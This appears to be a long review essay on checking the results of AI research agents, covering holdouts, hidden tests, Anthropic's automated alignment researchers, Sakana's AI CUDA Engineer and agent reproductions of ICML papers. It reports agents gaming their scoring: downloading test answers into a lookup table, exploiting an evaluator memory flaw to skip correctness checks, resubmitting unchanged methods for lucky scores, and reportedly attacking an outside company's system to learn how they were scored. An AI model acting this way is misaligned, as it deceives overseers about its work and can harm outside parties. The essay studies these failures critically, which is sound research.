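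The three-hour results also support this explanation. Overfitting through repeated feedback should grow as a search continues, but the version with self-reported scores was already 16.5 points behind after three hours. This evidence is not decisive, because eight agents can make many attempts in that time.

The experiment cannot isolate noise as the cause, because hidden evaluation changed several things at once. It imposed a common split, hid the labels, moved the scoring outside the agents' control and added a selection set. Comparing the two ways of choosing an entry suggests that the selection set contributed little, but any of the other changes could account for the gain. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also describe a bug that gave perfect validation scores whatever the data, which is neither sampling noise nor overfitting. They set out to explain a decline, but in their own runs the average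 with self-reported scores fell by only half a point between 24 and 72 hours, so it would be more accurate to say that progress stopped.

A more direct test would use one hidden set to rescore every program from the runs with self-reported scores. If the best programs kept improving while the chosen entries did not, the problem would be how entries were chosen. If the programs themselves stopped improving, false scores had probably misdirected the search.

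Other studies give mixed support. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) also finds a gap on MLE-bench between the entries agents choose and the best ones they produced, especially when successive attempts share little information. The paper hypothesizes, but does not test, that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods among the candidates and not with the number of submissions. This would fit the noise explanation.

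Agents do sometimes overfit in the ordinary sense. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran two agents in the same unsupervised loop on data about Quran recitation. One memorised the rows it was scored on, while the other kept to general solutions even when this lowered its score, and each behaved the same way in every run. The search in *cua-speedrun*, which had results from only six models, also overfitted. The claim about noise is therefore plausible for MLE-bench with hidden labels and fairly large datasets, but it should not be extended to research agents in general. Hambardzumyan and colleagues themselves expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

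Their evidence also concerns the quality of the chosen entries, not the gap between an entry's search score and its test score. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap directly on 18 machine-learning research tasks. The benchmark shows agents only validation results for 100 steps, then runs the best program once on a held-out test set. It records the absolute difference between the improvements on the validation and test sets. Because it counts any result below the baseline as zero improvement, the measure cannot distinguish a gain that vanished from one that turned into a loss.

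### Testing research decisions in materials prediction

A good test score shows that a finished model works, but not which of an agent's changes made it work. In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the changes separately. Their agent, running on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tried to improve models that predict the properties of inorganic materials. They used ten tasks from Matbench, a public benchmark. Four of the tasks give the model only a material's chemical composition, and the other six also give it the positions of the atoms in the crystal.

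The researchers ran a separate search for each type of change:

- A feature search could alter the physical and chemical descriptors that the model uses as inputs.
- A model search could alter the learning algorithm and its settings.
- A representation search could alter the learned numerical encodings of the chemical elements.
- A data search, which they ran only on the composition tasks, could add training examples from outside sources.

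They checked that each search left all other files unchanged. The seven searches had a limit of 100 attempts each, but one completed an extra attempt as it was stopping, for a total of 701.

Before the searches began, Ning and colleagues set aside part of the data for each task as an outer holdout. They divided the rest into five parts. To score an attempt, their evaluator trained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeated this for each part, and gave the agent the average improvement over a baseline. This inner score guided the search, and averaging over five parts made it less likely that one lucky split would redirect it.

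When a search ended, the researchers froze its best code and recorded a cryptographic hash that would reveal any later edit. They then used the inner scores to choose a frozen change for each task or keep the baseline. They scored the baseline and every frozen change on the outer holdout only after making these choices.

On nine of the ten tasks, the option with the best inner score also had the best holdout score. Some of the gains were large, including a 47.9% reduction in error for the formation energy of perovskites, a family of crystals. The exception was the task of predicting the energy needed to peel a single layer from a material. The chosen feature change reduced the inner error from 42.85 to 38.79 but increased the holdout error from 25.53 to 26.11. This holdout contained only 128 materials, the fewest among the six tasks with crystal structures.

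To test whether nine matches could be luck, Ning and colleagues shuffled the option labels in all 2,880 possible ways, keeping the composition tasks separate from the structure tasks. The shuffles matched 2.3 tasks on average, and only four matched nine or more (p = 0.0014). The inner scores therefore carried information about which type of change worked best. The test does not show that each of the nine gains was statistically significant, and a choice is easy to confirm when one option halves the error and the others hardly reduce it.

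The holdout also revealed a false gain that testing only the chosen models would have missed. On the six structure tasks, the frozen representation change improved the average inner score by 1.4% but increased the average holdout error by 3.0%. The researchers had not chosen this change for any of the tasks, because a feature or model change always had a better inner score. Without a separate test, the search record would still have listed the representation change as a modest improvement, and another team might have adopted it.

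This is why Ning and colleagues certify research decisions as well as finished models. Later researchers often reuse a new descriptor or encoding in a different model, so they need to know whether that change helped. If an agent had put all its changes into one model, the large gain from better features could have hidden the damage from the new encoding. Testing each decision requires more holdout comparisons than testing one final model, but the researchers ran all the comparisons after the search had stopped, so the results could not influence what the agent tried.

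The evidence that the representation change was harmful is weaker than the evidence that it was not generally useful, because it improved the holdout score on three of the six tasks and most of the damage came from the two smallest datasets. A further experiment supports the negative result. With the same learning algorithm, adding 216 numbers that encode the chemical elements increased the error on crystal vibrations by 20%, while adding nine descriptors of the crystal structure reduced it by 17%.

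Ning and colleagues then combined the frozen feature and model changes for the structure tasks. The combination reduced the average holdout error by 26.3%, compared with 19.0% for the better of the two changes on each task. However, they chose to try it after seeing how the individual changes had performed on the holdout, and then scored it on the same holdout. One such adaptive step probably adds little error, and they kept the combination out of their main result, but the 26.3% does not have the same protection against overfitting to the holdout as the nine matches.

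The researchers present their results on Matbench's official test, which rotates through five splits, as background rather than as a second independent test, because four of the five test sets contain materials that the agent had used during its search. The outer holdout comes from the same public collections as the training data. It can therefore certify that a change helps to predict similar materials, but not that the change would help with unfamiliar materials or in much larger models.

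### A wrong law that made correct predictions

In materials prediction, an accurate model can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. A claim to have discovered a law of nature needs more than accurate predictions, because a wrong law can agree with the right one under the conditions tested. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests both predictions and explanations in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. For example, one world may have invisible particles that pull on the visible ones, and another may have a force whose strength changes over time.

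An agent investigates a world in rounds. It chooses the starting positions, velocities and charges of some test particles and the times at which to measure them, and the simulator returns their paths with 5% noise. After its last round, the agent submits a program that predicts how particles move and a short written explanation of the law. The researchers then apply two tests:

- **Prediction.** The program predicts the paths of new particles, which the simulator generates without noise. The mean squared error must be below 10% of the variance of those paths.
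- **Explanation.** A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, compares the explanation with a marking scheme that experts wrote for that world. The explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1.

The agent sees neither the new paths nor the marking scheme, and it passes only if it meets both standards.

Wiemann and colleagues tested 11 language models, and the best ones ranked differently under the two standards. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, with a normalised error of 0.002 compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 passed more worlds, 26.4% with one attempt and 50% with five, compared with 21.7% and 36.4% for GPT-5.5. With more rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving, but its explanations did not improve significantly after the fourth round. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to settle on one form of law early and then adjust its parameters.

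He and colleagues found a clearer example when they examined 31 archived runs on this benchmark. One agent had experimented only under mild conditions, in which the wrong force law and the right one produced the same motion. It submitted the wrong law, which the prediction test could not detect because the law reproduced every held-out path to within the noise. Only the test of the explanation could reveal the error.

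This can happen with a screened force, one of the types of law in the benchmark. It resembles ordinary gravity at short range but fades faster at long range. In a common form, its strength is the usual inverse-square force multiplied by (1 + r/λ)e^(−r/λ), where r is the distance and λ is the screening length. The screened force is 0.5% weaker than ordinary gravity at a tenth of the screening length, 26% weaker at one screening length and 80% weaker at three. An agent could easily miss the 0.5% difference in noisy data. If it tests only short distances, it could reasonably conclude that the force is ordinary gravity, and held-out paths at short distances would appear to confirm this.

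More held-out paths of the same kind would not help, because both laws predict them equally well. The test needs paths from conditions where the two laws disagree. If researchers can anticipate the wrong laws an agent might propose, they can include such conditions and may not need a judge. Often they cannot anticipate these laws, and then an explanation is useful evidence because it commits the agent to a claim about conditions nobody has tested.

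In another run that He and colleagues describe, the prediction test was too lenient. The world had three hidden types of particle, and the agent's law had the wrong form but still met the benchmark's limit on prediction error. Its explanation scored 0.4, below both the passing score of 0.75 that He and colleagues give and the 0.9 given in the benchmark paper. When they repeated the run and showed the agent how badly its laws fitted its own data, it identified the three types of particle, and its prediction error was 90 times smaller. In this case, a stricter limit on prediction error might have caught the mistake without any judgement of the explanation.

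A single language model judges the explanations, and it comes from the same company as one of the leading contestants. Wiemann and colleagues note that this judge gave GPT-5.5 higher marks than Opus 4.7 when both had 2, 4 or 8 rounds of experiments, which is some evidence against favouritism. They accept that several different judges would be better. The judge's task is also much easier than a scientific reviewer's, because the marking scheme contains the right answer. Nobody has such a scheme for an undiscovered law, so this method can measure how well agents make discoveries in simulations but cannot certify a discovery about the real world.

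An agent may also propose the right law without having shown that it is right. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) therefore has a judge decide separately whether the law is correct and whether the agent's experiments support it. To count as correct, a law must make the right predictions for every experiment the agent was allowed to run, including those it never ran. The second verdict is more relevant to real research, where people have to judge a claim by its evidence because they cannot look up the answer.

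### Keeping the test out of the agent's reach

A hidden test can't certify a result if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, encountered this problem at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. They built Albert, a system in which several language-model agents propose hypotheses, choose experiments and carry them out with simulated instruments. Albert explores five invented worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causation. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those of real science, so an agent can't recall them from its training.

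In early runs, some agents could see logs or working folders from previous attempts, and they sometimes tried to read them instead of discovering the rules by experiment. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence for anyone trying to solve the problem. But the runs were no longer independent, and a model could get credit for rules that another model had found. To prevent this, the researchers isolated each run and restricted the agents' memory.

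Isolated runs can still pass on some of what they learn. In a separate test, Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 compounds, and Rowstron and Chadha let some versions pass general advice to later runs, such as to recheck promising results. Software removed exact parameter values from these notes so that later runs could inherit a strategy but not an answer. The experiments gave noisy measurements, but the final score came from the simulator's true values, so a lucky measurement could not raise a mixture's score.

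Scoring for the five worlds was less strict. Gemini and GPT models counted how many of the hidden rules each submitted theory had identified, and people checked many of the results. Rowstron and Chadha reported the best of three runs for each world and did not deduct points for false rules. They acknowledge that a theory with three true rules and two invented ones could score as high as one with only the three true rules. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, but its score does not show how many false ones it may have added. The score can therefore certify that a system found something real, but not that its whole theory is sound.

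Isolating runs from one another also doesn't stop an agent from finding answers on the public internet. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. They then read all the solution code and found problems with five of the 11. On a task about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, including the test answers, and built a table to look them up. It scored 100%, compared with a published record of 78%. On another task, it had trained on public data that contained the test items. On the other three, it had used pretrained models that had probably seen the benchmark or had already learned nearly the same task.

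The five record-beating results on molecules and time series were all clean, but only one of the six on language and code was. The agents had trained the molecular and forecasting models from scratch, whereas on the language tasks they had many opportunities to use public models and datasets that overlapped with the test. A perfect score might have aroused suspicion by itself, but people found the milder cases only by inspecting the code.

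An agent may look for information about the test outside the system it is supposed to use. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI agents under evaluation had attacked an outside company's system in July, apparently to learn how their work was being scored.

Blocking access during a run doesn't remove what the language model learned in training. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that a longer search on MLE-bench may help partly by giving the model more chances to recall one. Recall would undermine any claim that the agent discovered the method, but the final program's test score would still be correct, because a recalled method can predict new cases as well as an invented one.

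The most direct protection is to keep the test material unpublished. Rowstron and Chadha have not released the details of their worlds, and Wiemann and colleagues have published only 11 of their 22, although other researchers can ask for access to the rest. Secrecy makes leaks less likely, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check a test for badly chosen rules or faulty marking. It also cannot remove a bias already built into the test. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, a nearly identical version of their report, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) ask whether worlds created with the help of language models might be easier for language models to solve.

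## Repeating a result under new conditions: Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

A hidden test can show that a finished model works on new cases of a familiar kind. A claim that a research method works is broader, because other people will want to use the method on different tasks and models. The direct way to check that claim is to try the method under those conditions. In April and August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published two studies in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In both, agents running on Claude searched for better ways to train other models, and researchers then tried the winning methods outside the setting of the search.

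### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with judgements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers simulate this by having a small, weak model label the training examples for a stronger one. The strong model may copy the weak model's mistakes, or the imperfect labels may bring out what it already knows, so that it outperforms the weak model.

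The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.25. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative score.

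In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two open Qwen models, one about eight times the size of the other. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. With the accuracies in the example above, the two results would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

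The comparison was not quite equal, because the human researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had some human help, as each started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

### A held-out set that the agents could query

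Both scores come from test data that the models did not train on. Some of it came from the same two collections as the training examples and some from two other collections. The researchers removed all the labels from the agents' working environment. To learn how well a method worked, an agent sent its predictions to a remote program, which returned the PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked.

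The test set was therefore kept out of training, but the agents received scores on it during their search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made it a validation set. The two additional collections had the same problem, because the agents received scores on those too. Some agents also exploited the scoring instead of improving the training, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

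In the example above, the agents' lead over the humans would be about 15 percentage points of accuracy. An agent with unlimited access to exact scores could in principle gain more than that just by fitting the test items, as the majority vote among random guessers did. The 0.97 therefore needs support from data that the search never used.

Wen and colleagues tested the winning method on a different task rather than on a fresh set of chat preferences, which would have shown whether the method had merely fitted the old test items. Success on a new task is stronger evidence than success on fresh items, because it also shows that the method is useful more widely. Failure is harder to interpret, because a method could fail on the new task even if its original result was sound.

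### From chat to mathematics and coding

The researchers used two of the agents' best methods to train models that judge whether mathematical solutions and computer programs are correct. They could adjust the settings for each task but not add or remove parts of a method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. Most methods that the human researchers had tuned scored around 0.2.

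The 0.94 on mathematics is good evidence that the best method did more than fit the chat test items, since those items could not have helped it judge mathematics. If the researchers chose the settings by their test scores, the transfer results are somewhat too high, but choosing among a few settings is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.7. The coding result is about twice the human baseline but about half the method's chat result. The method was better than the alternatives, but its 0.97 on chat does not carry over to every task.

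The second method may have failed because it relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. More chat data, even if carefully hidden from the agents, could not have revealed this limit because the strong model's predictions were good enough on chat.

Testing on new data exposes a method's reliance on accidental patterns only if the new data lack those patterns. When agents searched directly on mathematics and coding, some of their methods relied on accidental patterns in the datasets. These methods still did well on separate, harder test problems because those problems contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend searching on several datasets and then testing on entirely new ones.

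### The null result on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and data about which chat answers are more helpful. The best configuration raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, within the noise. According to the technical report, the method had a PGR of 0.78, although the company's summary calls it the agents' most effective method. The trial therefore probably does not show how the method that reached 0.97 would have performed.

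The 0.78 method treats the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence. It asks the untrained strong model which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders. It also estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of items. It then combines the two by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, and trains the strong model on the result. Suppose that the teacher prefers answer B and is right on 60% of such items. If the strong model gives A a 70% chance, the combined odds for A are

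(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 1.56,

or a probability of 61%, and the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the combined probability is 42%, and the teacher's label stands.

On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to usefully correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because they made the model choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first. This is a reasonable guess, but at least three explanations fit the result.

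The null result on Sonnet 4 may have occurred because the agents overfitted their method to small models. They chose it from many attempts on a single dataset and a single pair of models, so it may depend on peculiarities of that pair. Researchers could check this by freezing the method and testing it on other pairs of small models with fresh chat data. If it failed there too, Sonnet 4's size would not be needed to explain the null result.

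The effect could also be real but depend on scale. In that case, the frozen method should work on new pairs of small models and become less effective as the models grow. The researchers' own, more specific explanation is that the gain depends on how informative the strong model's preferences are, whatever its size. They could test this by letting Sonnet 4 reason before it chooses. If its preferences became more informative and the gain appeared, the gain would have been missing earlier because of how they asked for those preferences.

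The trial may also have been too small to detect a real gain. If two models each score about 75% on the same 2,000 comparisons and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about one point. An observed gain of 0.5 points would then be compatible with anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2.4. Detecting a true gain of 0.5 points in four trials out of five would take about 59,000 comparisons. Measuring the variation between training runs would also require repeated runs.

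The significance of a half-point gain also depends on how much Sonnet 4 could have improved. Half a point would close half of a one-point gap between teacher and ceiling, but only a fortieth of a 20-point gap. Training Sonnet 4 on correct labels in the same trial would show how large the gap was and whether the test could detect an improvement. The trial changed the model, its size, the data and the training system together, so the null result alone cannot show which of these mattered.

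### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested methods much more widely. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of unwanted behaviour to reduce, and five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent wrote a program that trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Before training, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which the system froze so that the agent could not change its explanation after seeing the result.

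For each failure, the agents received scores on three to five benchmarks, some from different parts of the same collection, but could not see the test questions. One more benchmark was held out of the search. The agents did not know which one it was and received no scores from it, and the operating system blocked them from reading its data.

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Withheld benchmark | Gap closed in the search |
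|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's belief) | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |
| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | 79% |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 41% |
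| Deception under pressure | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench | 82% |
| Hallucination (claims that a source does not support) | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 40% |
| Social bias | Reference letters, biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with two people and new occupations | 60% |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench questions on European privacy law | 57% |
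| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the user's goal) | Tests of reward choices and rubric tampering | Reward choices in MACHIAVELLI | 96% |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, verbal confidence, AbstentionBench | Science questions from SciQ | 39% |

The last column resembles PGR, except that the upper end is a perfect score. Training that raises a score from 50% to 80% closes 60% of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If it fails to improve even one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

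The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten failures. If training had made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Some withheld benchmarks differed more from the optimised ones than others did. InjecAgent tests prompt injection on a model that uses tools, whereas the withheld test for power seeking used more games from a benchmark the agents had optimised. The researchers also required each withheld benchmark to test the same mechanism as the other benchmarks for the same failure. The deception tests, for example, cover lying under pressure but not lying on instruction.

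For each failure, they next chose the leading method that scored best on the withheld benchmarks and used it to train a larger model. The larger models were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains on the withheld benchmarks persisted. This is a stronger test of the method than giving the original model new questions, because the training itself has to work again. However, the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

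The withheld benchmark had by then been used to help choose the method, so it was no longer a completely independent test. The resulting error is probably small. Among three equally good methods with independent errors, the best score on 200 questions would be about three percentage points too high. Chen and colleagues accept that the benchmark had become a validation set for this choice and used a separate audit as the final test.

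### Simulated audits

The researchers ran the audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. Another language model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Conversations had one, three or five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length, and this was also true of the larger models.

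Chen and colleagues also audited several less successful methods for two of the failures, with 100 three-turn conversations per method. These results show how well the search score predicted the audit score:

| Model or method | Audit score for deception | Audit score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
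| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The search score was useful for separating bad methods from reasonable ones, but the winner was little or no better than a method from the middle of the ranking. On deception, the worst of the audited methods made the model less honest than no training did, despite a slightly positive search score. The winning method for prompt injection closed 79% of the gap in the search and lowered the audit score by 6.6 of a possible 7.7 points, or 86%. The winning method for deception closed 82% of the gap in the search but only 28% in the audit.

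These percentages are on different scales, and the audit rating depends on the worst moment of a conversation, so they should not match exactly. With only four methods for each of two failures, the researchers could not tell whether further progress in the search had stopped helping or was helping more slowly. They suggest that the benchmarks may have offered no more useful information, or that such small models may have reached the limit of what half an hour of training can achieve.

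Another experiment shows the same weakness in the search score. For power-seeking, agents allowed to submit only unusually novel ideas found a method that matched the original winner's search score of 41% but had a much better audit result. For sycophancy, the restriction raised the search score from 23% to 34% but worsened the audit result.

### Why several benchmarks were necessary

The agents in April had searched on a single task. To test whether the wider range of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues ran a team that could optimise only Open-Prompt-Injection. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on one Tensor Trust test and −11.9% on the other, where it did worse than the untrained model.

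The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark withheld in the main study. Testing on InjecAgent alone would have made the method look general, even though the method failed both of the other tests. A withheld benchmark can be secret and still share the features of the optimised benchmark that the method depends on.

The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, assigning each team a different benchmark. The agents proposed 1,188 methods, and the system trained and scored 453 of them. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but each team's winning method changed scores on the three benchmarks the team had not seen by an average of no more than 0.03 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is strong evidence that the main study needed several benchmarks in the search, and it may help explain why the April methods did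 not transfer reliably.

### What the training did to other abilities

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the August system tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It rejected a model if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model.

The winning methods passed, but the instruction-following score fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The test used only 200 prompts and would usually miss a fall of less than 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the test rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities were unchanged. The ten results are not independent, because they used the same prompts and some of the same models, but a fall in all ten suggests a real decline that the individual tests were too small to confirm.

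### The comparison with 28 researchers

The comparison with humans was broader than in April. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and trained each model three times with different random seeds. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

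The researchers could not see results or revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each score. The geometric mean made this difference matter more, since a promising idea could score zero because of one fault that a second attempt might have fixed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero.

Anthropic illustrates the comparison with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six human proposals closed 20%. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the agents' figure covers only the best results from several searches, and the human figure covers all six proposals. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' results. The agents' best method in the main search closed 82% of the gap and was 20% better than that proposal, which implies that the proposal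 closed about 68%.

Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also favours the agents. Suppose that 150 methods all raise the scores on three 200-question benchmarks from 50% to 90%, which closes 80% of the gap. If their errors were independent, the luckiest would appear to close about 86%. But the methods were all tested on the same questions, which should make the error smaller, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole 14-point lead on deception. Of 1,601 attempts, the researchers classed 39 as cheating, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance.

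On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. This suggests that much of the agents' advantage came from being able to test and refine their ideas. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find, rather than as a direct contest. A fairer contest would give human researchers the same number of scored attempts, then test both sides' final methods on data that neither had used.

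The repeated searches are good evidence for a separate claim, that agents can reliably find methods of this kind. Results on deception were similar, at 82% in the main search and 85% on average across searches. The searches do not show that any one of the methods works on other benchmarks or models, because each search used the same benchmarks and the same small model.

### The check became the target on larger models

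For much larger models, the researchers used the Petri audit to guide the search, because running dozens of benchmarks after every attempt would have taken too long. Agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in two open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger.

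The system rejected models that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the originals did. Most of its rejections were for this reason, and both winning models barely passed. With hundreds of attempts, the agents were likely to find a model that just met the limit, so passing is weak evidence that the winners were as helpful as the originals.

In a further trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, their best attempt had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the April result on Sonnet 4, but the agents had optimised for the same audit that produced the 65%. The evidence that their methods work on a production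 model is therefore weaker than the evidence from small models, where the search had not used the audit.

### One company ran both the search and the checks

The August study kept its final test for the small models out of the search, but Anthropic conducted both. Its models proposed the methods and inspected the code, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented the audit scenarios and judged the conversations. If Claude models share a blind spot about deception, for example, an agent could fail to address one form of it and the audit could miss the same form. Such correlated errors could occur even if no information about the audit had leaked to the agents.

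*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce undetected systematic errors, and that people could combine even correct results into overconfident safety assessments. Chen and colleagues reply that their problem is safer to automate because objective benchmarks, rather than fallible human judgement, decide whether a method works. This answers part of the concern, but some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and the audit depends entirely on one. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a production model would normally receive.

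Anthropic has released the agents' software and the benchmarks, so other researchers can repeat the work. The most informative repetition would apply the winning methods unchanged to other developers' models and have people or another company's model conduct and judge the audits.

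## Re-running published claims, and how much a replication adds

Anthropic's researchers could test their agents' methods because they had the code and the models. In other cases, outsiders download and run what a research group has released. In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs). The system wrote many versions of each kernel, timed them and developed the fastest ones further if their output passed a correctness check. Sakana reported that its kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

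Outsiders soon tested the kernels. Sakana had listed one as about 150 times faster than PyTorch, but a reader who timed it found it about three times slower, so the reported speed-up was about 450 times too high. Within days, Sakana issued a correction explaining that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation program handled memory, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also exploited weaknesses in some of the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, strengthened the evaluation program and promised to revise its results.

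The original score did not establish that a fast kernel did the whole calculation. A program that skips part of its work can be very fast, so a search for speed will favour such programs whenever they pass the check. Running Sakana's evaluation program again would probably have given the same false result, because the flaw was in that program. The reader found the error by measuring the kernel differently.

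### Agents that re-run conference papers

In July 2026, SAI Labs published a much larger study. Its agents examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), about 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions. The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments where they could and compared the results with the published ones. This was mostly reproduction, since the agents used the original materials.

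Press accounts disagree about how many of each paper's claims the agents reproduced. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that 92 papers had at least five testable claims, and that the agents reproduced "more than two" of the claims in only 34 of them. Inc. Russia gives the threshold as more than two claims in five. This fits the most detailed account, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, which puts the threshold at 40% of a paper's claims. The difference matters for papers with more claims. A paper with ten would need three successes under Qazinform's wording and five under Inc. Russia's.

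All three accounts report that 34 papers had more than 40% of their claims reproduced and that only eight had more than 80%. But Huxiu counts these among 105 papers whose re-runs the agents completed, rather than among the 92. The share above 40% is therefore either 32% or 37%, and the share above 80% is either 8% or 9%.

These figures do not mean that most of the claims were false. SAI Labs calculated the scores in two ways to separate claims that failed from claims that the agents had not properly tested. The median paper had 28–30% of its claims reproduced when every claim counted, and 42–50% when SAI Labs left out experiments that the agents had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on their hardware. Both figures mostly exclude papers without public code, which made up more than a third of the 168.

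The second score removes some of the agents' failures, but a remaining mismatch may still arise because the paper's claim is false, the released code differs from the code behind the published result, or the agent made a mistake. The agents often ran into missing files, incomplete instructions and broken software dependencies. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody could rerun those experiments as published.

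A few cases were clearer. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. That directly contradicts the claim, regardless of how well the agent runs experiments. Another paper contained a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its code included neither the judge nor a script that could produce the table. The scores are therefore unsupported, though this doesn't show that they are wrong.

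Cost also limits what a re-run can test. SAI Labs estimated from Google Cloud's prices that a full re-run would cost about $8,900 for the median paper and more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105. The most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million.

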